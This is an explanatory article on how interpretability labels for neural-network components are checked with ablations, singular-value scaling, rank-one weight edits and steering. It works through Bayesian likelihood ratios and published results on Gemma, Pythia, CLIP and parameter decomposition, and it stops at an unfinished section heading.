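# Testing Interpretability Labels with Targeted Weight Edits

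## What an interpretability label claims and what a weight edit changes

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work consists of labelling pieces of a network, called components. A label is a short description of what a component responds to or does, such as "this direction carries background scenery" or "this part handles German". Labels matter because engineers may act on them, for example by monitoring or removing a component they believe carries a harmful behaviour.

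A weight edit is one way to check a label. A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. A weight edit deliberately changes some of them without ordinary retraining. If a component really handles German, weakening it should damage the model's German but not its French. How strongly this result supports the label depends on where the label came from and exactly what the edit changed.

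### The transformer

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and then a matrix called the unembedding converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

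*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the way that much of the later work does. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do cancel earlier additions.

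Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. The heads run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. A head's attention pattern determines how much each earlier token counts, and its value-output matrix W determines what the head copies from those tokens and in what form. If A_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, and x_j is the vector at token j, then the head adds the sum of A_ij W x_j over all j to the stream at token i.

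An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the stream with its input weights to get a single number, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds its output weights to the stream in proportion to the result. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) treats a neuron's input weights as readers and its output weights as a writer.

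### A weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces

The same description of reading and writing applies to any weight matrix. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector w and a row vector rᵀ. Multiplying an input x by it gives (r·x)w, so the matrix measures how far x points along r and outputs that amount of w. The vector r is the read direction, the input pattern the matrix responds to, and w is the write direction, the output pattern it produces.

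Singular value decomposition, a standard result of linear algebra, breaks every matrix into a sum of such pieces:

W = σ₁w₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂w₂r₂ᵀ + σ₃w₃r₃ᵀ + …

The read directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the write directions. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are ordered from largest to smallest, and each sets the strength of its piece. If a piece has a singular value of 3 and the input has an overlap of 2 with its read direction, the piece outputs 6 times its write direction. If the input is at right angles to the read direction, the piece outputs zero, however large its singular value.

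*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. Each head in the study has 64 pieces. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* does something similar for the MLP layers of GPT-2 language models and calls the pairs "detector–effector" units.

The decomposition always exists, but each piece may not do one job that a person could name. The mathematics requires the singular vectors to be at right angles, and the network may not be organised that way. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two pieces into each other gives an equally valid decomposition, and when they are close, a little noise in the matrix mixes the pieces. A label on one piece of such a pair may therefore describe an accident of the calculation.

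### What gets a label

Some early interpretability labels described single neurons. For example, GPT-4 gave one neuron in GPT-2 XL the label "days of the week." But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe with a short label, so researchers looked for better units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations (the vectors that the model computes on a given input) as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with its neurons and found that, for 82% of the features, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. The features were also easier to interpret than the neurons on average. For example, the label "unknown entity" describes a feature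 in Google's Gemma 2 2B that activates on names of people, films or songs that the model cannot answer questions about. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which weakens the case for giving up on neurons.

Singular directions are the pieces of the decomposition above. Gentile and colleagues describe one write direction in CLIP with the phrases "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". A reader might shorten these phrases to "beach".

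A parameter subcomponent is also a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, with one read and one write direction, but a training procedure called parameter decomposition finds it. Subcomponents need not be orthogonal, and a matrix may have more of them than it has rows or columns. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split a small language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ever had any effect. One subcomponent is labeled "fires on commas and semicolons".

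An editor can change neurons, singular directions and parameter subcomponents directly because they are parts of the stored weights. An autoencoder feature is a direction in the activations, so to remove it from the weights, an editor must first work out which matrices read or write that direction.

### Where labels come from

The most common labeling method starts from inputs. A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records how strongly the component activates on each token, and looks for what the strongest examples have in common. Language models now do most of this last step. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A language model then predicts from the label alone where the neuron will activate, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and real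 activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers typically follow essentially the same routine.

Other labels are based on a component's output. Multiplying the component's write direction by the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the component promotes most. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give a language model the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and ask it for a description. CLIP's image encoder has no such vocabulary, so Gentile and colleagues express each write direction as a weighted mixture of a few concepts from a large dictionary, without showing the model any images. Avrahamy and colleagues combine input and output evidence by giving a language model both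 the promoted tokens and the examples that activate the component most strongly.

### Why this evidence is correlational

A list of strongly activating inputs shows when a component is active, but not how that activity affects the model's later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and it would get the same label in either case. OpenAI therefore warned that even high-scoring labels are "simply describing a correlation".

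The text that activates a component and the output it promotes are sometimes about entirely different subjects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that activates mainly on text about business and finance but promotes the idea of war in the output. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two subjects, but the effect would be hard to guess from the inputs alone. Across several models, labels made from inputs were better at predicting what activates a component, and labels made from outputs were better at predicting what happens when someone amplifies it, often by wide margins.

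*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored 0.8 or higher. The labels were poor even as descriptions of when a neuron activates, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The "days of the week" neuron activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The high scores were based on only ten text samples per neuron, five of them chosen because the neuron was strongly active there. So few samples rarely include the cases that would expose an error.

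The paper then tested the labels by changing neuron values. In one example, the model is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but the neurons labelled as number neurons are set to the values they take on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Tests of this type on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places gave no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. The results show that a good score did little to guarantee that a neuron carried the labelled concept, though they don't prove that the neurons do nothing, since some other task might have revealed an effect.

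Gur-Arieh and colleagues rightly class labels from favoured words as correlational, although these labels look closer to cause and effect because they concern output. The calculation skips every later layer, any of which could cancel or transform what the component wrote, and it doesn't account for whether the component is ever active when the label would require it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the second point about autoencoder features, using a toy model where the true features are known. In that model, a learned direction can match a true feature while the autoencoder fails to activate that direction when the feature is present.

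A subcomponent can also be active on many inputs but affect the output on only some of them. Braun and colleagues describe one in an attention layer that responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but they estimate that it affects the output mostly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This is because the subcomponent helps form a query, which has no effect unless an earlier token has a matching key. The label "fires on existence and state verbs" therefore describes when the subcomponent is active, but is too broad as a description of when it affects the output.

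### Four interventions, and how they overlap

To get past correlation, a researcher has to change the component and watch the model's behaviour. Four interventions do most of this work.

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to a neutral value such as its average over many inputs.
- Singular-value scaling multiplies one singular value of a weight matrix by a chosen factor. The piece becomes stronger or weaker, and its read and write directions stay as they were.
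- A rank-one edit adds to a weight matrix the product of one column vector and one row vector. Inputs that point along the row vector then produce an extra output along the column vector.
- Steering adds a vector to the network's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

These overlap. Take the piece with singular value σₖ and set that value to zero. The new matrix is

W′ = W − σₖwₖrₖᵀ

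This is singular-value scaling with a factor of zero. It is an ablation, because the piece now contributes nothing, and a rank-one edit, because the new matrix differs from the old one by the product of one column and one row. More generally, scaling σₖ by a factor a adds (a − 1)σₖwₖrₖᵀ to the matrix, so scaling one singular value is always a rank-one edit. Not every rank-one edit scales a singular value, because a rank-one edit can also connect a read direction to a write direction that the original matrix never paired with it.

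Avrahamy and colleagues remove one concept from a neuron by subtracting from its weight vector w the part that lies along the concept's direction v, which leaves w − (w·v)v when v has length one. This changes only one row or column of the layer's weight matrix, so it too is a rank-one edit, and it also ablates part of the neuron. Steering can also be equivalent to a weight edit if the added vector follows the right rule.

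### Permanent edits and temporary ones

A weight edit stays in the model, so every later input passes through the changed matrix at every token, including inputs the editor never considered. The effect depends on how much the input overlaps with the read direction rₖ. The edit above leaves the matrix's output unchanged for an input with no overlap and removes a lot from it for an input with a large overlap.

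An activation edit acts only where someone applies it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) describes how earlier researchers steered Gemma by adding the "unknown entity" feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the instruction. They used a strength of roughly twice the length of the stream vector. They edited no other tokens and no other prompts. Ablations vary in scope. Braun and colleagues remove some subcomponents from the whole model and others at a single token of a single prompt.

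If a component labelled "German" also helps with Dutch, a permanent weight edit will harm the model's Dutch wherever it occurs, and a broad enough test will find the damage. Steering on a handful of German prompts would not reveal the problem. But an edit at one token makes it easier to tell where an effect began, because a weight edit also changes the computation at all the earlier tokens.

### What a successful edit leaves open

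Gentile and colleagues set to zero the singular values of directions in CLIP whose labels referred to backgrounds, and the model became better at classifying birds in photos where the surroundings did not match the birds' habitat. This result would be expected if the labels were correct, but how much more confidence in them does it justify?

The same result could have other explanations. Any edit of that size might have helped, although accuracy fell slightly when Gentile and colleagues zeroed the same number of singular values at random. The directions might encode something besides scenery that the bird test doesn't measure. Or the edit might have worked through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use to produce the behaviour. This last concern is strongest for steering. Che and Li found that pushing the "unknown entity" feature far beyond its usual values makes Gemma decline to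 answer, while values that the feature takes on ordinary inputs barely change how often it declines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise argues that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that a claim about how the unedited model works needs further evidence.

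## Turning a label into a prediction that an edit could refute

The label "this component handles German" is hard to refute because almost any result can fit it. If weakening the component damages the model's German, the label looks right. If Dutch suffers too, the label can be widened to "German and related languages". If nothing changes, another component may have taken over the work. Testing the label requires writing down a prediction before the edit, and "handles German" can be turned into at least four different predictions.

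### Four claims in one label

The input claim is that the component activates on German text and not on other text. This can be checked by running the model on several languages, without editing anything. The output claim is that the component's activity changes what the model does with German, for example by making the correct next German word more likely. Checking that requires changing the component. The location claim is that this component produces the effect, so the same edit to its neighbours should harm the model's German much less. The exclusivity claim is that the component does nothing else, so the edit should not affect the model's performance on French, arithmetic or code.

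Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. If a component supports Dutch as well as German, the output claim is true but the exclusivity claim is false. If weakening any of a dozen neighbours hurts German just as much, the output claim is still true but the location claim is false. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar practice for the whole field, in which researchers would write every claim as a set of components and connections, an intervention, and measured outcomes for preservation, localization and minimality.

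### Why a label from inputs may not predict outputs

A label drawn from activating inputs supports at most a claim about what activates the feature, but people who edit models usually need a claim about how the feature affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often both claims hold for the same feature. They sampled 100 autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," boosts the listed tokens.

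Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the opposite. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it at low or medium strength did not make the model write that word. At high strength the model kept repeating "school", with only an occasional "primary", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The label therefore describes the feature's input correctly but does not predict its output well, even though the feature clearly has an effect. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but amplifying it reliably made the model mention hair.

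*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar case, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two matched for 41% of the features. For 23% the output description was a broader version of the input one, for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

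A component can also affect the output without responding to the matching input. In the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, some pairs of features point in opposite directions along a single line, and the autoencoder's matching direction never activates for one feature in each pair. Ablating the direction therefore has exactly zero effect on that feature, but steering along the same line still produces the feature, with little effect on anything else.

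Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason why activation data cannot settle the output claim. Let F(h) be the model's output as a function of its activations h. Ordinary prompts vary h only in certain directions. Take a vector z at right angles to all of that variation, and let h₁ be the activations on one of the prompts. Now imagine a second model whose output is

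F(h) + z·(h − h₁)

The extra term is zero on every ordinary prompt, so every correlation between activations and outputs is the same in both models. But an edit that adds u to the activations changes the second model's output by an extra z·u. If u has any part outside the ordinary variation, z·u can be any number, depending on z, so the activation data don't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect.

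Someone with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with real ablations of single features in four models. The gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. A linear probe fitted to activations at the final token did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as an error. In one example, picked after the main analysis, Gemma completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first on activation evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

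### How much an effect should count

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a result:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(effect if the label is right) / P(effect if the label is wrong)

Odds are the probability that the label is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If most edits of the same size would produce the effect, this ratio is close to 1, and even a dramatic effect is very little evidence for the label.

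The more often a meaningless label would pass a test, the less a pass can support the label. In the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a language model reads three batches of text and picks the one that fits the label. One batch comes from a model steered with the labelled feature, and the other two come from models steered with random features. A meaningless label passes about a third of the time, so a single pass can multiply the odds that the label is right by at most about three.

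### Suppressing an answer and redirecting it

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, which provide real numbers for this calculation. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and breaks up the computation of the MLP layers. For each factual prompt, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Birardi and Paulo ran several related prompts and recorded where each feature peaked. They then used fixed rules to sort the features into groups with labels like "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

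On a prompt about Fort Wayne, Gemma answers "Indianapolis". If the labels are correct, suppressing the features labelled for Indiana and its capital and amplifying those labelled for Minnesota and its capital should change the answer to "Saint Paul". As a control, Birardi and Paulo did the same with random sets that had the same number of features in the same layers, drawn from outside every labelled group.

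A swap can count as successful if the original answer disappears (suppression) or if the predicted new answer appears (redirection). Each ratio in this table is the labelled rate divided by the random rate.

| Domain | Suppressed: labelled / random | Ratio | Redirected: labelled / random | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US capitals | 92.8% / 83.4% | 1.1 | 72.8% / 0.7% | about 100 |
| Books | 64.4% / 88.1% | 0.73 | 77.8% / 0% | above 20 |
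| Products | 64.4% / 87.4% | 0.74 | 41.7% / 7.6% | 5.5 |
| Paintings | 37.8% / 74.4% | 0.51 | 18.9% / 1.1% | 17 |

The suppression figures use one default setting, while the redirection figures use the best result found for each pair in a search. For books, no random set succeeded in any of the 90 pairs, so the true random success rate is probably below about 3% and the ratio above 20. The ratio for paintings depends on a single random success.

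Suppose a researcher initially gives the labels a 20% chance of being right. Seeing the original US capital disappear raises that to 22%. Seeing the predicted new capital appear raises it to 96%. In the other three domains, random sets suppressed the original answer more often than labelled ones, so suppression there is weak evidence against the labels. Birardi and Paulo explain that any disturbance covering enough of the relevant computation will suppress an answer, but only features that carry the new answer's identity can produce it.

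Redirection can also show what is wrong with a label. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the features labelled for the company should have led the model to the founder, Palmer Luckey. The edit fully suppressed the original answer, but the model shifted towards "Rift", the product's name. A researcher who measured only suppression would have counted the edit as a success.

### How far to trust the ratio of 100

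The ratio for US capitals is probably too high, because the labelled result for each pair was the best of seven combinations of feature groups, while the random result was the best of three random sets. Both results also came from a search over edit strengths. With one fixed combination (state and capital features) at the default strength, the labelled rate falls from 72.8% to 43.6%.

Searching over combinations of features can make an edit succeed much more often, as an early version of one control shows. Birardi and Paulo took the 100 features with the most influence on the Dallas answer and tried to redirect the other 49 states to Austin. This worked for 69% of the states when the procedure could pick subsets using the group labels, but for 12% when it had to use all 100 features together.

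The paper also reports conflicting random rates, 0.7% for the best of three random sets after the search and 4.6% for the average random set before it. The best of three can't do worse than their average, so the two figures can't both be right under a single scoring rule. If 4.6% is correct, the ratio is at most 16, and the researcher who started at 20% should end at 80% or less.

"The label is wrong" can also mean several things besides that the labelled features are no better than random ones. The labelled features may simply have high influence. Birardi and Paulo tested this with sets of high-influence features, matched to the labelled sets in total influence. These redirected 4.2% of US swaps, a ratio of 17 between the labelled sets and the controls. The control that bears most directly on the labels kept the same features and shuffled their names. With 22 features that a person had chosen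 and grouped for the Dallas prompt, edits using the correct names redirected 38 of 49 states to Austin, and edits using the shuffled names redirected none.

Multiplying the ratio by itself for each of the 2,450 swaps would be wrong because the results are far from independent. The swaps reuse the same 50 states, and some states almost never work as targets. The study also covers only one model and one kind of factual question, and it edits activations rather than weights. It often amplifies a feature well beyond its original activation, so the model may not normally use the features that way.

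### When the predicted effect fails to appear

Ablating single features gives a similar ratio and also shows how to count a failure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled autoencoder features in Pythia, a family of small open language models, by the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. If the label describes what the feature does, removing the feature should hurt the model's predictions more where that token comes next than elsewhere. On fresh text, 45% of 405 labelled features passed this test, compared with 0.5% of controls, which were features with similar activity but different labels, tested on the same token. The ratio of these pass rates, 90, describes the labels on average, since the 45% comes from a mixture of right and wrong ones.

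How strongly failure counts against the 55% of labels that failed depends on how often the test misses a real effect. The study checked this with directions built from gradients to influence the token in question. In the two settings with the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions. If it is equally sensitive to correctly labelled features, a failure has a probability of about 0.1 when the label is right and nearly 1 when it is wrong, so a failure cuts the odds that the label is right roughly tenfold. In the two settings with the larger model, the built directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is only weak evidence against a label. Activating features where they are normally silent supported more of the labels (65%), so some features that failed the ablation test may still have the predicted effect in another form.

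### What to write down before editing

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a refutable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, several of them well known, and found that none included a test that could have refuted the assumptions behind its causal claims. Only three examined, even partly, how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, so these counts aren't an estimate for the whole field. They want authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or name a finding that would count against it.

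The timing of a prediction matters as much as its content. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that researchers who set a numerical bar before the analysis cannot quietly weaken a claim that misses it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive a model's training, followed this practice. It committed its predictions and thresholds to version control, along with results that would refute its main hypotheses, either before the data existed or before anyone had read them. Two of the seven refuting results that applied occurred. When a measurement or an intervention failed its own validity check, the study counted the prediction as neither passed nor failed. The same rule should apply to a failed ablation in the larger Pythia model.

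Researchers who plan to check results as they arrive or search for counterexamples need error bounds that account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides bounds that remain valid however often the evaluator checks. The number of control edits also limits how large a likelihood ratio the test can support. If none of 50 control edits produces the effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a ratio above about 17 can't be trusted.

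The form below has five entries. The example is a component labelled "German", and its thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Predicted change | Halving the component's strength changes how well the model predicts unseen German text |
| Direction and size | Prediction error on German rises by at least 5% |
| What must stay unchanged | Error on Dutch, French, English and code, each within 1% of its old value |
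| Control | The same edit to 50 components in the same layer that have similar strength and activity but no German label |
| Result that counts against the label | German error rises by less than 5%; or more than two of the 50 controls raise it by 5%; or error on Dutch, French, English or code moves by more than 1% |

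## Testing a label by removing the component

The most direct way to check a label is to remove the component and see whether the labelled behaviour gets worse. But there is no neutral way to remove part of a network, and a badly chosen edit can make a wrong label look right. The rest of the network can also make up for the loss, so the behaviour may not get worse even if the label is right.

### What goes in the component's place

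Later layers still read a value from the component after its removal, so the researcher has to choose that value.

| Method | What later layers receive | What it assumes | How it can disturb the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero replacement | Zero | Zero means "absent" | The component may never be near zero on real text |
| Mean replacement | The component's average over a set of inputs | The average says nothing about the current input | The average may lie between the values the component really takes |
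| Resampling | The component's value on a different input | The two inputs differ only in the labelled property | Values that never occur together now do |
| Projection, w − (w·v)v | The output of a neuron whose weights have lost their part along v | The concept lies along the single direction v | The neuron changes on every input that overlaps with v |
| Row zeroing | Zero for one output number of a layer, at every token | Zero means "absent" everywhere | As for zero replacement, on all inputs at once |

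*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement for a component's output. Suppose a component outputs 12 on German text and 9.5 on everything else, with an average of 10. Setting the output to zero changes it substantially on all text, by 12 on German and 9.5 elsewhere. Setting it to its average changes it by 2 on German and 0.5 elsewhere, which comes much closer to removing only the German signal. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a component's output as a constant average plus a part that varies with the input. In these terms, zero replacement removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the varying part.

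The choice between replacing units with zeros and replacing them with their averages matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested both methods on the 1% of units most closely tied to each grammatical rule it studied. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two methods gave almost the same pattern of damage (correlations of 0.988 or higher), because the units' averages were already close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages often are not close to zero, the correlation was 0.54. Removal tests also need a control, because removing random units can lower accuracy too. In this study, mean replacement lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9% for the selected units and 5.8% for random ones.

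A component that is either strongly on or fully off may never take its average value, so mean replacement can also create unfamiliar states. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to separate the loss of a function from the network's reaction to unfamiliar values. The study therefore repeated its main comparison on Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of replacement. With mean replacement, removing the neurons tied to one domain lowered accuracy by 6.2 points in that domain and by 0.6 points in others.

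Such repeats are useful because the replacement can change the conclusion. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for finding the important parts of a model. Several gradient-based methods did well when the test swapped in values from other inputs but far less well when it used zeros. For a cautious estimate, researchers can use optimal ablation, which picks the constant that damages the model least. Zero and the average are also constants, so neither can do less damage on the same data.

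Most weight edits that remove a component replace its value with zero at every token. A weight edit can also imitate mean replacement by zeroing a row of the matrix and storing the average in the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. It can't imitate resampling, because the replacement value in resampling changes with the input.

### Splitting a model into removable pieces

Braun and colleagues built a whole method around removal. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, writes each weight matrix of their model as a sum of subcomponents plus a small remainder:

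W = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + w₃r₃ᵀ + … + Δ

A second network learns to give each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output at that token, while 0 means that removing all or part of it should not.

Training tests these values by multiplying each piece by a factor between its importance, g, and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. The output has to stay close to the original model's for any choice of factors. Other parts of the training objective favour decompositions in which few pieces matter at each token and each piece matters on few inputs. In the finished decomposition, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 active pieces matter at a typical token.

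There are too many combinations of factors for a computer to try them all, so training uses some random factors and some adversarial ones. An optimiser adjusts the adversarial factors step by step to change the output as much as possible.

The unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination because the simpler test, removing them all together, can miss important pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose piece A adds 8 to a word's score and piece B subtracts 8. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant in the simpler test. But removing only A lowers the score by 8, and removing only B raises it by 8, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

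The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that match every output without revealing anything about how the model works. A decomposition could include one piece for each training example, designed to reproduce the model's answer on that example alone, and label all the other pieces unimportant there. This fails under the stricter rule because the pieces for other examples can stay partly on and change the answer.

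Deleting a subcomponent sets its output to zero, so Braun and colleagues are only partly right to say that working on parameters avoids the need to choose a replacement value. Training makes zero harmless for subcomponents of low importance, but an output of zero can be as unusual for an important subcomponent as for any other component.

### What happened when they removed labelled pieces

One subcomponent in the second of the model's four attention layers seems to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced that attention in every head that had much of it, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix made almost no difference. This supports the claim that the behaviour depends on this subcomponent in particular. The comparison is uneven, though, because the labelled subcomponent is also the largest in its matrix and matters on 97% of tokens.

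A second test used the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the unedited model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A subcomponent in the last attention layer appears to carry forward the information that "princess" is female. When Braun and colleagues deleted it, the model's top prediction became "his".

A redirected answer is stronger evidence for a label than a suppressed one, but "his" may also be the model's default. The pieces that most strongly support "his" after "prince" also respond in female contexts, and running the princess sentence with only those pieces produces "his". If "his" is the default, anything that weakens the female signal could cause the same switch, including damage to pieces earlier on the route. The test shows that the piece matters for the pronoun's gender in this sentence, but gives little reason to think it is the only such piece.

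The most detailed removals concern the text "<u,v>". After "v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547.

| Removed | Probability of ">" | What becomes more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.547 | |
| One piece of the layer 3 MLP | 0.158 | Other delimiters, such as ")" and "," |
| One piece of the layer 2 MLP | 0.243 | Other delimiters |
| Both MLP pieces | 0.046 | Other delimiters |
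| Attention-output pieces in layer 1 | 0.015 | An end-of-text marker, now the top prediction at 0.056 |
| Attention-output pieces in layer 2 | 0.02 | ")", which rises from 0.079 to 0.279 |
| Attention-output pieces in layer 3, except one | 0.498 | |

The two MLP pieces seem to act almost independently. Removing the layer 3 piece divides the odds of ">" by 6.4, and removing the layer 2 piece divides them by 3.8. If the two effects were fully independent, removing both pieces would divide the odds by about 24, and the measured factor is 25. The pieces' labels should mention angle brackets specifically, because the model still predicts some kind of delimiter when the pieces are removed.

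The probability of ">" is not enough on its own to show what the attention pieces do. It falls by nearly the same amount whether the pieces removed are in layer 1 or layer 2. Removing the layer 2 pieces makes the model predict the wrong kind of bracket, which suggests that they help identify which bracket is open. Removing the layer 1 pieces leaves the model with no strong prediction, which is much weaker evidence of what they do.

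Removing the exception in layer 3 as well nearly destroys the model's performance, and is a clear case of an edit that pushes the network out of its normal range. Braun and colleagues think this happens because the piece sets the typical size of later activations, and that it does nothing sophisticated with brackets. Someone who looked only at the size of the damage might label the piece "closes brackets".

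### Six pieces that seemed to explain "her"

To explain why the model predicts "her" in the princess sentence, Braun and colleagues also searched for the fewest pieces that would keep "her" likely with everything else removed. Six were enough, giving "her" a probability of 0.895. These pieces form two routes that make sense to a human reader. One carries femaleness from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the score of pronouns.

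A second search, which also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial removals, kept 150 pieces. The table shows the probability of "her" for each set when the other pieces are removed in each of three ways.

| Pieces in the explanation | Others fully removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed adversarially |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
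| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Removing some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces can ruin the prediction, even though removing all of them does no harm. The six pieces raise the score of "her", but they don't suppress the routes that raise the scores of other words. In the full model, other pieces do that. Removing everything except the six takes away both the competing routes and the pieces that suppress them, so "her" easily gets the highest score. An adversary can ruin the prediction by removing only the suppressing pieces and leaving the competing routes in place.

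Even before the adversarial test, the six pieces looked like an incomplete account of the model's computation, because they give "her" a probability of 0.895 and the full model gives it 0.586. A complete account should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answer. By this standard the 150 pieces are incomplete too, since they give "her" a probability of 1.000.

The bracket example can be checked against the full model. Braun and colleagues took a 158-piece explanation of ">" and deleted its attention-output pieces in layer 1. When everything outside the explanation was fully removed, the probability of ">" stayed near 1.000, as if layer 1 did nothing. When the removals outside the explanation were chosen adversarially, it fell to 0.021. Deleting the same layer 1 pieces from the full model gives 0.015, so the adversarial test was accurate, while full removal missed the effect almost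 entirely.

A fixed ablation tests only one altered network, the one missing every other piece. Passing it supports the claim that the six pieces can produce "her", but not that the other pieces are irrelevant. Random removals didn't expose the error either. Braun and colleagues believe that the same problem affects a large fraction of published work searching for small sets of important components.

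Adversarial tests can also be too strict. Braun and colleagues let an adversary weaken only the pieces rated unimportant, then measured the change in the model's output using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when all of the model's weight matrices were zeroed. With enough steps, an adversary can therefore severely damage the model using only "unimportant" pieces. Some of this damage probably comes from pieces that the method underrated, and some from tiny accidental interactions that would add up only in very rare combinations.

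Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require, but they suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. The case against the six-piece explanation doesn't depend on the exact requirement, because four steps of optimisation were enough to break it.

### Removing one concept from a neuron

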